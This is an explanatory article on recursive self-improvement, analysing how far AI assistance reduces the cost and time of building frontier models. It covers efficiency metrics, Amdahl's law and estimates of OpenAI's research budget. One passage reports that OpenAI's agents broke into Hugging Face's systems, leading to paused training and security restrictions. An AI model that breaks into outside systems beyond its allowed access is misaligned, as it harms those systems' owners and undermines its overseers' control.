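# Recursive self-improvement in AI development and its effect on the cost and pace of progress

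## How a frontier model is built and how AI came to help

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems do some or all of the work of building more capable AI systems. Mathematicians and writers speculated about it from the 1960s on. It became ordinary engineering practice around 2025, when Anthropic, OpenAI and Google began to hand programming and experiments to their own models. If each generation (one model and the development cycle that produced it) makes the next one cheaper or faster to build, the gains could accumulate, but they could also run out. Which happens depends on which parts of the work AI can take over and how much the remaining parts slow the whole process.

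### From idea to release

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or the larger models in Anthropic's Claude series. It is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers build one by choosing a design for the network and then finding good values for the weights. The large companies used to publish their methods, but according to the software vendor Arize, they mostly stopped around the time of GPT-4 (2023), and Microsoft's 109-page report on its model MAI-Thinking-1 was a rarity in 2026. Most public knowledge of how Anthropic and OpenAI use AI internally therefore comes from the companies themselves.

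The work starts with someone deciding what to try, such as a change to the network's design, a new kind of training data, or a more efficient way to run the same calculation. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in the field, divides AI research and development into deciding, designing, building, running, analyzing and communicating. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorts the output of the company's coding agents (models that write and run code over many steps with little supervision) into these phases. Output grew in every category between January and August 2026. Research and infrastructure code dominated in January, and technical help and run monitoring rose notably after that. High-level planning remained a minimal fraction throughout, and people at OpenAI still set the priorities and judge which ideas are worth pursuing. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published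 in June 2026, similarly reports that staff still have to give Claude a goal but often no longer need to specify a method.

Researchers then test the idea in small experiments, because full-size training runs are too expensive for guesswork. They train one small model with the change and one without it, compare the two, and repeat at larger sizes if the gain holds up. AI writes the experiment's code, starts the run and reports on the outcome. At Anthropic, it now writes most of the code added to the company's codebase. Anthropic gives each new Claude release code that trains a small model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3-fold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a 4-fold speedup.

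That test has a fixed goal and an automatic score, so it is about as easy to automate as research gets. Anthropic also gave a group of Claude agents a looser task, the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of that gap in a week. The agents closed 97 percent over 800 cumulative hours, using roughly $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. That last limitation is serious for building a successor, because small experiments are useful only to the extent that they predict the results of large runs.

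Meanwhile, other staff prepare the training data by removing duplicates and junk from web text, books and code. Earlier models now generate some of this data. When GPT-5 launched in 2025, OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck described a loop in which the previous model helps generate training data for the next, according to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*. Choosing what to train on is still the kind of research decision that OpenAI leaves to people.

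Pretraining gives the model its general knowledge. The network receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), and a training algorithm adjusts the weights to make the right answer slightly more likely. This step is repeated an enormous number of times, on thousands of chips, for weeks or months. The loss, which is the average size of the prediction error, measures progress. AI agents monitor and repair these runs. In one case at Anthropic, a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little else. Claude tested one setting after another, traced the crashes to a single debugging flag and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic says this would normally take two to three days. Management decides whether to start a run. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing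 human control?*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November 2026 that the company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January.

After pretraining comes reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, such as a mathematics problem or a programming job, a checker scores the attempt, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. This stage can matter as much as the one before it. In November 2026 OpenAI published its internal pretraining measurements, and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that they show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. On his reading nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from training after pretraining, and pretraining has begun to improve again only since GPT-5.3. (The measurements may contain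 artifacts, and OpenAI concedes that it had little held-out text to test on.)

People make the large decisions here too. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to deploy, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Further security restrictions on Astra followed on 7 August, and the number of chips used for Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent in the next week. But OpenAI found that its teams offset about 85 percent of that drop by moving freed computing power to other models.

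Throughout this process, developers test the model's abilities, check it for dangerous skills, and look for bugs and unintended behaviour. AI does some of this checking. An automated Claude reviewer reads every proposed change to Anthropic's code, and Anthropic estimates that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website claude.ai. Both companies also use AI to judge whether their agents succeeded at a task, so AI itself produces some of the evidence about its usefulness in research. People decide what the results mean and whether to release the model.

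Companies often use a new model in their own research before releasing it, according to *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Anthropic announced on 30 November that after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research on the capabilities of future ones. It calls the rule experimental.

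### How to count compute and progress

A better training method lets a company reach the same result with less computing power, or "compute". Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so a method that needs a quarter of the compute raises it 4-fold. The policy writer Dean Ball notes in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* that Amodei has put the yearly gain from human-driven research at individual companies at about 4-fold. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training compute needed to match the pretraining loss of GPT-2, a 2019 model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Other estimates collected in the paper range from 1.5-fold a year for pretraining small models to 10-fold for all stages of training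 together.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Suppose last year's model took 100 units of training compute. Researchers have since found methods that would reach the same level with 25 units, so algorithmic efficiency has gone from 1 to 4. The company also has more chips and uses 300 units to train this year's model. Its effective compute is 300 × 4 = 1,200 units, twelve times last year's, although its training compute is only three times as large. AI research can directly increase the factor of 4, while the factor of 3 depends on money, chips and electricity.

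The multiplication is valid only if a method saves the same proportion at every model size, which is doubtful. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that pretraining efficiency has improved 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at frontier scale.

Companies also use compute for things other than the model they release. Experimental compute goes into trial runs and tests, while research inference is the compute used to run AI models as research workers. (Inference means running a finished model, as opposed to training it.) Cheaper research labour does not make an experiment run any faster. An agent may write the code for a trial in a minute, but the trial may still occupy a thousand chips for a week. A company that keeps adding agents to a fixed stock of chips eventually hits this compute bottleneck. Outsiders can't easily tell how close the companies are to it. Cunningham and colleagues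 found no public data on the share of research spending that goes to research inference.

### Three claims under one name

People who argue about recursive self-improvement often mean different things by the term. Researchers at METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, reviewed recent uses of it. Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, among others, apply it to any feedback from a model's capabilities to the improvement of models. Nathan Lambert reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Anthropic means a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and the *Technical primer* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) likewise gives full automation as the common meaning. The term can therefore refer to three claims: that AI contributes to its successor, that AI does all of the work, and that progress keeps speeding up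 with no growth in staff, compute or other outside inputs.

AI now does some of the work of building a frontier model, but not all of it. Agents write code and repair training runs, while people choose the goals. At OpenAI, more than half of the successful agent tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. In a November 2026 letter, AISI wrote that self-improvement without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

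Fully automating AI research does not guarantee that progress will accelerate. For example, a company with no human researchers and a fixed number of chips might produce a new generation of AI every six months. The first fully automated generation might cut the compute needed for a given level of capability by 40 percent, the second by a further 20 percent, and the third by a further 10 percent. Progress would be slowing even though AI did all the research, because the easiest savings were found first.

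The reverse is also possible. Cunningham and colleagues define self-sustaining acceleration with human labour held constant, not reduced to zero. A company with a steady thousand researchers would meet this definition if each generation of models raised the researchers' output enough to bring the next generation sooner. A company whose progress speeds up while it buys more chips every month has not shown that it meets the definition, since the chips may account for the speedup. Almost all the acceleration observed so far has happened while companies were also adding chips.

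### Good's argument and the economists' objection

The British mathematician I. J. Good made the classic argument in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that outdoes any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design an even better one. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, extended the argument in 2001 and 2008. Cunningham and colleagues credit him with popularizing the name "recursive self-improvement" and think it plausible that he coined it.

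Economists object that ideas become harder to find. Bloom and colleagues (2020) studied research in industries from agriculture to semiconductors and found that steady progress had required ever more research effort. This objection applies only to the last step of Good's argument, from "each machine can design a better one" to "the improvements come faster and faster". The second improvement may take so much more work than the first that the better machine can't make up the difference.

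Suppose a research team with constant staff starts from an algorithmic efficiency of 1 and adds 0.5 in a year, which is growth of 50 percent. Once efficiency reaches 2, the team must add 1.0 a year to keep growing at that rate. If past discoveries help it add only 0.7, growth falls to 35 percent and keeps falling. If the team adds more than 1.0, growth speeds up. Economists express this as an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 percent and the others stay fixed. Here the output is the yearly addition and the input is the efficiency already reached. Growth accelerates by itself only if the elasticity is above 1. In the industries that Bloom and colleagues studied, it was well below 1.

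Unlike better wheat, which can't do agronomy, a better AI model can do AI research, so research effort can rise without anyone hiring. Even if ideas get harder to find, the capacity to find them may grow faster. Historical studies of software and AI algorithms, as Cunningham and colleagues summarize them, also put the elasticity too low for acceleration, unless one counts the extra feedback loop in which better models speed up the research. The objection therefore shows that Good was wrong to say an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" happen, but not that one is impossible.

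AI researchers interviewed for the newsletter The Attack Surface accept that AI can improve AI development but disagree about whether the improvements compound. Ball describes the sceptics as pointing to scaling laws. If a tenfold increase in compute takes a model from 90 to 99 percent reliability, the next tenfold increase takes it only from 99 to 99.9. This example shows diminishing returns to compute, which are distinct from diminishing returns to research. The optimists answer that algorithmic efficiency still offers plenty of easy gains. Anthropic adds that the field advances mostly by people scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, seldom by flashes of insight, and that Claude is good at this work. That is a fair reason to expect a great deal of automation, but it is little evidence of how long researchers will keep finding problems they can fix. Participants in CSET's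 workshop were not confident that new data would settle the disagreement, because the two sides hold different assumptions about how AI research works.

Some parts of the dispute can still be measured. These include how much of the work of building a model AI does, and how much money, time or compute that saves. They also include whether a saving carries over to the next generation or benefits the company only once, and whether each new saving is harder to find than the last.

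## What a 20 percent saving in each generation would add up to

One popular projection, in Zero Shot Press' *The Recursive Loop* (2026), a chapter of a self-published book, assumes that savings carry over from each generation to the next. The chapter describes how OpenAI used its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex to find bugs in the model's own training code and flaws in its evaluations. It then supposes that such help cuts the cost of training by "even 15 to 20 percent". In its projection, the first generation saves $100 million, the second $200 million and the third $400 million, and within a few generations the cost of a model falls steeply while its abilities keep growing.

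Zero Shot Press gives no source for the percentage or the dollar amounts, so they are an illustration and not evidence. They are also inconsistent if each model would otherwise have cost the same. A saving of $100 million is 20 percent of $500 million, but savings of $200 million and $400 million on the next two models would be 40 and 80 percent, and the next doubling would save $800 million on a $500 million model. A constant 20 percent produces savings of $100 million, $200 million and $400 million only if the three models would have cost $500 million, $1 billion and $2 billion. The company would then pay $400 million, $800 million and $1.6 billion, so its costs would rise.

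The chapter supports the trend with release dates rather than costs. It lists four OpenAI releases, in August, November and December 2025 and February 2026, and describes each as arriving faster than the last. But the gaps are about three months, one month and two months, so the last gap was longer than the one before it. A company can also release updates more often without training anything more cheaply. The chapter later concedes that hardware and safety reviews limit the loop. It also gives two tests of its thesis, neither of which involves cost. It says the thesis weakens if, by the end of 2027, release intervals level off at six months or more, or AI's contribution levels off below half of the engineering effort.

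### Four meanings of "compound"

Suppose a model of some fixed ability would cost $500 million to build without AI, and AI cuts that cost by 20 percent in the first generation. How the cost changes in later generations depends on why it fell in the first.

The saving may come only from AI doing recurring work more cheaply. Every new model needs new code, and agents write it for less than engineers would cost. Each generation would then cost $400 million instead of $500 million, but the saving would not compound, so the fifth model would be no cheaper than the first.

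AI may instead find a better method that stays in use. If each generation keeps the earlier methods and finds another that removes 20 percent of the remaining cost, the cost after five generations is 0.8⁵ = 33 percent of the start, or $164 million. With savings of 15 percent per generation, it is 44 percent. The savings compound, but each is smaller in dollars than the last: $100 million, then $80 million, then $64 million.

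The savings could also grow because better models find more of them. Zero Shot Press seems to mean this, since it compares the process to compound interest at a rising rate. If the saving rises by five percentage points per generation, from 20 to 40 percent, the fifth model costs 16 percent of the original. The saving can't keep rising at that rate indefinitely, because it can't exceed 100 percent.

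Finally, each saving could be half the previous one, because the easiest savings are made first. With savings of 20 percent, 10 percent, 5 percent and so on, the cost would level off at about 65 percent of its starting value, however many generations followed.

Cost of each generation, as a percentage of the cost without AI:

| What happens to the saving | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
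| It recurs but does not accumulate | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| It stays at 20 percent and stacks | 80 | 64 | 51 | 41 | 33 |
| It stacks and grows by 5 points each time | 80 | 60 | 42 | 27 | 16 |
| It stacks but halves each time | 80 | 72 | 68 | 67 | 66 |

All four start at the same place, so a company that has measured one generation can't tell which row it is in.

If ideas become harder to find, as the economists argue, the savings should shrink. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, notes that researchers have already used up some easy gains, such as removing duplicated text from training data. Better AI may or may not make up for this. In Tadepalli's model, acceleration sustains itself only if the range of research AI can do grows fast enough and the cost of running it falls fast enough. Both conditions held in 49 percent of his simulations, so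 diminishing returns alone don't determine whether acceleration sustains itself.

Past efficiency gains came in unequal steps. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), a single change accounts for 72 percent of the measured gains at 2023 levels of compute, counted in doublings. This was the move from LSTMs, an older kind of network for text, to the transformer, which current frontier models use. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. On this evidence, a company might see several generations of small savings and then one very large one. However, the measurements come from small models, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cautions that the paper extrapolates across five orders of magnitude to reach frontier scale.

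### How much of the bill AI has to touch

A 20 percent saving on the whole bill requires a much larger saving on whatever part AI works on. Call the share of the cost that AI touches f, and the factor by which it shrinks that share k. Before AI, the cost is f + (1 − f) = 1. Afterwards the touched part costs f/k and the rest still costs 1 − f. The difference is

total saving = f(1 − 1/k).

If AI affects a quarter of the cost of a model and makes that work five times cheaper, the saving is 0.25 × (1 − 1/5) = 20 percent. On a $500 million model, $125 million of work now costs $25 million and the other $375 million is unchanged. Halving the cost of work that makes up 40 percent of the total also saves 20 percent. The saving can't exceed the share of the cost that AI affects, so if that share is only 15 percent, AI can't save 20 percent even if it makes that work free.

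This makes stacking these savings harder than it looks. In the next generation the bill is $400 million, of which only $25 million is for work AI has already made cheaper. Another five-fold reduction in that part would save $20 million, or 5 percent. To save 20 percent again, AI has to start on work it has not done before. If it makes each part of the budget five times cheaper only once, it must have reached 84 percent of the original bill by the fifth generation, up from 25 percent in the first. How a real research budget is divided among tasks therefore matters more than a large saving on one of them.

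A better training method can escape this limit, because it reduces the cost of the training run itself and researchers can improve on it again. This corresponds to a large f and a k only slightly above 1, repeated many times. But Cunningham and colleagues describe two ways such a series can stall. If a model's total compute is the sum of what two processes use, and AI improves only one of them, the other eventually uses nearly all of it, so the result is a temporary "growth spurt". Some methods also have a ceiling. A program that runs a chip at half its maximum speed can at most double its efficiency, and three successive savings of 20 percent already multiply efficiency by 1.95.

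### The same formula for time

For time, the formula is better known as Amdahl's law, from a 1967 paper on parallel computers. If f is now the share of the time that a task takes and k is how many times faster it becomes, then

speedup = 1/((1 − f) + f/k).

With f = 0.25 and k = 5, the speedup is 1.25, so a project that took ten months takes eight. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper about AI in hardware design, gives an example in which AI speeds up a smaller share of the work. If writing a candidate design takes 20 percent of the time and AI makes it 20 times faster, the whole project becomes only 1.235 times faster. Even if the writing were instant, the project would be only 1.25 times faster.

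*One Mean Can't Rule Them All* (2026) shows that when AI speeds up tasks by different factors, dividing each task's share of the original time by its speedup and adding the results gives the new duration as a fraction of the old one. Suppose that coding takes 30 percent of a project and becomes ten times faster, analysis takes 20 percent and becomes twice as fast, and experiments take 50 percent and stay the same. The project then takes 0.03 + 0.10 + 0.50 = 0.63 of its original time, a speedup of about 1.6, and experiments take up most of the remaining time.

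Both versions of the formula treat f as fixed, but people change what they do when one task gets faster. METR (2026) examined what an 8-fold rise in code output would imply about Anthropic's researchers. If code is of little use without other research work, coding must have become at least 23 times faster, and the researchers must have moved much of their time to the other work. Their overall output would then be only 2.75 times higher. If code can largely replace the other work, they would instead spend almost all their time on coding. Anthropic says that human code review became a bottleneck once its staff began producing more code.

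Anthropic nevertheless argues that its evidence implies "compounding acceleration" even if Claude never learns to choose good research directions, because each researcher can steer far more work. Amdahl's law supports a weaker conclusion, that the work people still do limits the speedup. If setting directions took 5 percent of the original time and AI made everything else instant, work would go 20 times faster, but it could go no faster unless people also spent less time setting directions.

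Staff speed is also only one input to progress. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, estimates how much faster AI progress would go if AI were as useful as having everyone at Anthropic work four times as fast. It assumes that research progress grows with staff speed to the power 0.55 while experimental compute stays the same, so research would go about 2.15 times as fast. Roughly a third of AI progress comes from larger training runs, which faster staff do not affect, so AI progress overall would go about 1.75 times as fast. The exponent is a guess, and the alternatives that Redwood Research finds somewhat plausible, 0.3 and 0.7, give overall speedups of about 1.3 and 2.1.

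Development can even get faster while costing more, so faster releases don't prove that releases are getting cheaper. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) notes that total machine computation per improvement can rise while human effort falls, which speeds up progress if human effort was the limit. A company might pay more to run a thousand agents for a week than to employ ten researchers for the two months they would need to reach the same result.

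### Against ordinary progress

The compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance was falling long before AI did much of the research. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used more than 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023 to estimate that this requirement halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. At that rate, algorithmic efficiency rose almost 3-fold a year.

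If AI help saved 20 percent in each generation, five generations would multiply efficiency by 1/0.8⁵, or about 3, which is about as much as one ordinary year of progress. At 15 percent, five generations would add up to about nine months of progress.

The gain is still noticeable if generations are short. With two generations a year, the savings multiply efficiency by 1.25 × 1.25 = 1.56 on top of the ordinary factor of 3, for a total of about 4.7. Efficiency then triples in eight and a half months instead of twelve, so the growth rate is 1.4 times as high. If the savings and the intervals between generations stay constant, the growth rate stays at that level in the following years. Self-sustaining acceleration would occur only if the savings grew or the generations kept getting shorter.

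The comparison depends on how fast ordinary progress is, which nobody knows well. Epoch AI's best guess, counting every stage of training, is 10-fold a year, with an 80 percent range from 2-fold to 50-fold. The same two savings a year would multiply the growth rate by only 1.2 if ordinary progress is 10-fold a year, and by 1.6 if it is 2-fold.

Either way, the savings may never reduce spending. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) contrasts Amdahl's law with Gustafson's law (1988), which holds that people can use extra capacity to do more work in the same time instead of finishing the same work sooner. AI companies have behaved like this so far. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the growth in training compute for the largest models at about 5-fold a year. A company that saves 20 percent on training can get 1.25 times the effective compute for the same money.

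### Savings that would have come anyway

Costs fall even without AI's help, so a simple before-and-after comparison greatly overstates AI's contribution. In the example of the $500 million model, with stacked savings of 20 percent and two generations a year, a company could build a model of the same ability for about $10.5 million after five generations, or two and a half years. AI would have worked on every generation during that 98 percent fall, but ordinary progress of 3-fold a year would have cut the cost to $32 million anyway, so AI's contribution is the difference between $32 million and $10.5 million.

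If the baseline is a recent estimate of yearly progress, adding AI's savings to it counts them twice, because the estimate already includes whatever AI contributed. The data of Ho and colleagues largely avoid this problem because they end in 2023, and Claude wrote only a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's merged code before February 2025. But companies have since hired more researchers and bought more chips, so progress without AI's help may well be faster now.

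Savings from copying an existing model are also a poor guide to the cost of building a more capable one. In distillation, developers train a small model to imitate a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the capabilities of an earlier model, BERT, for 3 percent of its training compute. BERT did make its successor cheaper to train, but only because someone had already paid to train BERT, and DistilBERT did not reach a new level of ability.

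Anthropic ran into the problem of credit in practice when it assessed Claude Mythos Preview. It tracked its models with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score per model that combines many benchmarks. The score had recently been rising between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where the analysts divided the timeline. AI assistance would have been an obvious explanation. But Anthropic interviewed the people involved and attributed the gains it could identify to human research, done without significant help from the models of the time. (It withheld the details from the public as too sensitive, though external reviewers saw more.)

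In the first weeks of internal use, several people also claimed that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own. When Anthropic followed up, each contribution was real but smaller than it had seemed, or of a different kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach a person had specified. Anthropic checked only the positive claims, so it could have missed contributions nobody had noticed.

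## Which of OpenAI's research costs AI can reduce

How much AI can save depends on where the money goes, and companies don't publish that. The best breakdown for a frontier company is an outside estimate by Epoch AI, which found that about 10 percent of OpenAI's 2024 spending on research computing paid for training the models it released. The rest paid for experiments, training data and models that were never released. Halving the cost of the final training runs for released models would therefore have cut OpenAI's research computing bill by about 5 percent, although public discussion usually treats the cost of that run as the cost of a model.

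### How Epoch AI made the estimate

OpenAI rented nearly all its computing power from cloud companies in 2024. According to The Information and The New York Times, it spent $3 billion on training compute, $1.8 billion on running models for users, and $1 billion on research compute. The research figure was "amortized", meaning the cost was spread over several years' accounts, so actual research spending in 2024 was higher. Epoch AI assumed the cost was spread over two years, which makes it $2 billion. It then added the $3 billion for training, because outsiders don't know where OpenAI draws the line between training and research, for a total of $5 billion.

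To estimate the cost of final training runs, Epoch AI counted the models that OpenAI released or announced between the end of March 2024 and the end of March 2025, since models come out some months after training. The largest was GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimated that training it took 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a number based partly on satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona. Using the geometric mean of each range, the cost comes to about $390 million. GPT-4o, the video model Sora Turbo and several others bring the total to roughly $500 million.

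The assumption about amortization does not matter much. Final runs took about 12 percent of the total if the research compute was $1 billion, and about 8 percent if OpenAI spread the cost over three years. A bigger weakness is that the spending figures come from documents OpenAI showed to investors in September 2024, so the last quarter is a projection. Also, the other $4.5 billion is only what remains after subtracting the final runs, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of it went to experiments and how much to generating data or to large models that the company abandoned.

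### The same split elsewhere

Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to disclose their research compute when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares those figures with the estimated cost of training the companies' released models. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) uses better data, a count of the chip-hours that went into Olmo 3, a family of open models from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI.

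| Developer | Research compute | Share for final runs | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6 percent | Press reports and estimates |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3 percent | Company filing and estimates |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6 percent | Company filing and estimates |
| Olmo 3 | 8.34 million chip-hours | 17.8 percent | Measured |

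The differences between the companies may not mean much. MiniMax's higher share fits the idea that a company behind the frontier can copy what works and skip many experiments, but Z.ai was also behind and its share is close to OpenAI's. MiniMax's figure also depends heavily on one model, Hailuo 02, whose cost Denain and Wu could only place between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12 percent (a slight underestimate, because the total still includes the experiments behind them).

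All three company figures are shares of spending. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs account for a larger share of the calculations than of the spending. Morrison and colleagues mention this too, but conclude that it would widen the gap between development and final runs. That looks like a slip, since idle chips do fewer calculations.

The Olmo 3 data also show which stages need the most trial and error. Development used 68.5 percent of the chip-hours in pretraining, 91 to 93 percent in reinforcement learning, and 97.5 percent in the work on data mixtures and mid-training (a further round of training on selected data). An earlier accounting by Morrison and other colleagues, for models with a simpler training process, had put development at about half. They attribute the rise to the number of stages, each with its own settings and data to tune. *Olmo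 3* (2025), the technical report on the models, puts the cost of the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model at $2.75 million, for 56 days on 1,024 chips at $2 per chip-hour. At that price, the final runs for the whole family cost about $3 million and the development about $13.7 million.

### Salaries

Compute is only part of the research budget. The most detailed public estimate of the rest, now old, comes from *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), which covers GPT-3, GPT-4, Meta's OPT-175B and Google's Gemini Ultra. The researchers counted the people credited on each model, guessed how much of their time the model took, and multiplied by typical pay. Research staff made up 29 to 49 percent of the development cost counting company shares as part of their pay, and about 19 to 33 percent without the shares. Energy was 2 to 6 percent, and hardware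 made up most of the remainder.

The usual summary of these figures is that salaries make up a third of the cost, but that is probably too high for OpenAI today. Cottier and colleagues assumed that the total compute used to develop a model was 1.2 to 4 times the compute used in its final run. Their estimates for GPT-4 imply a factor of a little over 2, whereas the 2024 reconstruction implies a factor of 10. If salaries are a third of the cost at the lower factor, they are only about 10 percent at the higher one. But 10 percent is too low, because the $5 billion covers all of OpenAI's research, including projects whose staff are not among a model's credited contributors. The true share could be anywhere between 10 percent and a third.

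There is no clear sign that the split between salaries and compute has shifted since then. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that total staff at the frontier companies grew 2- to 3-fold a year from 2023 to 2025, while the world's AI computing capacity grew about 3.3-fold a year. Capacity also gets about a quarter cheaper each year, on the trend that Cottier and colleagues use, so spending on it would have grown about 2.4-fold a year. Unless pay per person changed a great deal, spending on salaries and compute grew at similar rates.

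These shares also indicate how much extra labour is worth. A company that spends its research budget well gets the same progress from the last dollar spent on each input. Cunningham and colleagues show that the elasticity of research to an input then equals that input's share of spending. If salaries are 20 percent of the budget, 1 percent more labour brings about 0.2 percent more research. Redwood Research's guess of 0.55 for the effect of faster staff would fit a company that spends over half its research budget on people. The two numbers can differ because making everyone faster avoids the trouble of coordinating a larger staff, but the gap suggests that 0.55 may be too high.

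### What AI can do about each cost

By replacing labour, AI can save at most the share of costs that goes to salaries. If that share is between 10 and 33 percent, a company that replaced all its researchers would still have at least 67 percent of its costs.

Experiments are the largest cost, and AI can avoid some of them. It can find a bug before a run starts or notice that a run has gone wrong. The final reinforcement learning runs for the first Olmo 3 reasoning model took about five days, and instability wasted at least one of those days. But an experiment that shows an idea doesn't work is still useful, and AI could make it unnecessary only by predicting the result. Morrison and colleagues count failed runs together with searches for good settings and comparisons of data, so even their figures don't show how much of the 82 percent anyone could have avoided.

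Cheap labour can also increase the number of experiments. In OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026), the company describes how GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship model of July 2026, improved its own draft model. A draft model is a small model that guesses the next few tokens so that the large one only has to check them. Sol designed and ran hundreds of experiments on it, which raised the efficiency of generating tokens by more than 15 percent. Few teams of people would have tried hundreds of variants of a component like this. The gain may well have been worth the cost, but the experiments still used chips. (Whether additional labour can make up for a shortage of experiments is a separate and unsettled question.)

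Final runs account for only 10 percent of OpenAI's spending, so making one more efficient can save no more than that. A better training method can save much more if it works at every size, because most experiments are training runs too and would also become cheaper.

AI could also reduce the cost of reinforcement learning and of producing training data, because both consist largely of running a model rather than adjusting it. In reinforcement learning, Olmo 3's reasoning models wrote more than 10,000 tokens per attempt on average, and the chips that adjusted the weights were idle about three quarters of the time, waiting for those attempts. Anything that makes a model cheaper to run therefore also makes it cheaper to train. OpenAI reports that Sol rewrote the low-level code that runs its models, and that this and related work cut the cost of serving them by 20 percent.

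If the same code made reinforcement learning 20 percent cheaper, it would save at most 3.4 percent of the whole budget, based on Olmo 3, where reinforcement learning took 17 percent of compute. OpenAI's share is probably different, and the company doesn't say how much of the 20 percent its engineers would have achieved without Sol.

Better code can reduce the chip-hours a company needs, but not the hourly rent for chips or the price of electricity. OpenAI says demand for its models is growing faster than its capacity, which gives chip owners little reason to lower the rent.

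### AI labour has its own bill

Agents that replace researchers also need chips. OpenAI reported in its launch post for the model family, *GPT-5.6* (9 July 2026), that the share of research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. Internal coding inference roughly means running models to write and fix the company's own code, so it is a large part of research inference.

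The figure means little without the starting share, which OpenAI did not give. A share can't exceed 100 percent, so the January share was at most 1 percent. If it rose from 0.01 to 1 percent, agents were still a minor expense in July. If it rose from 0.1 to 10 percent, they had become one of the larger items in the research budget. Epoch AI put OpenAI's projected research compute for 2025 at about $9 billion. On that budget, agents would cost $90 million a year in the first case and $900 million in the second.

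The same post gives a much smaller figure for the use of agents across the company, where the number of tokens they processed grew about 22-fold over the same months. One possible reason for the difference is that the token count includes departments such as sales and finance, which may have started from a higher level. Another is that researchers moved to larger models that need more compute per token. OpenAI cautions that usage does not measure research progress. A team that runs ten agents overnight uses ten times as many tokens as it would with one, even if none of them finds anything.

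When chips are scarce, running AI agents not only costs money but also takes chip time away from experiments. This lowers the value of AI labour most at the companies with the largest backlog of experiments.

### Cheaper capability, dearer frontier

"The cost of AI" can mean the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability, which falls quickly, or the cost of building the newest frontier model, which has mostly risen.

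The computing power needed for a fixed capability is falling. Epoch AI found that the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less on several measures. Prices have also fallen. At launch, OpenAI described the mid-sized GPT-5.6 Terra as comparable to GPT-5.5 at half the price. In the newsletter *Recursive self-improvement*, an investor writing as metacriticcapital claims that the price of running a model of fixed ability falls by 70 to 90 percent a year, or 3- to 10-fold. The newsletter offers little evidence for that range, although its low end is close to the yearly fall of about two thirds in training compute that Ho and colleagues estimated.

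Prices are an unreliable guide to costs. OpenAI cut the price of its small model GPT-5.6 Luna by 80 percent three weeks after the launch, and the cost of running Luna is unlikely to have fallen that far in that time. Competition and profit margins also affect prices, so a falling price doesn't show how much AI has improved the research.

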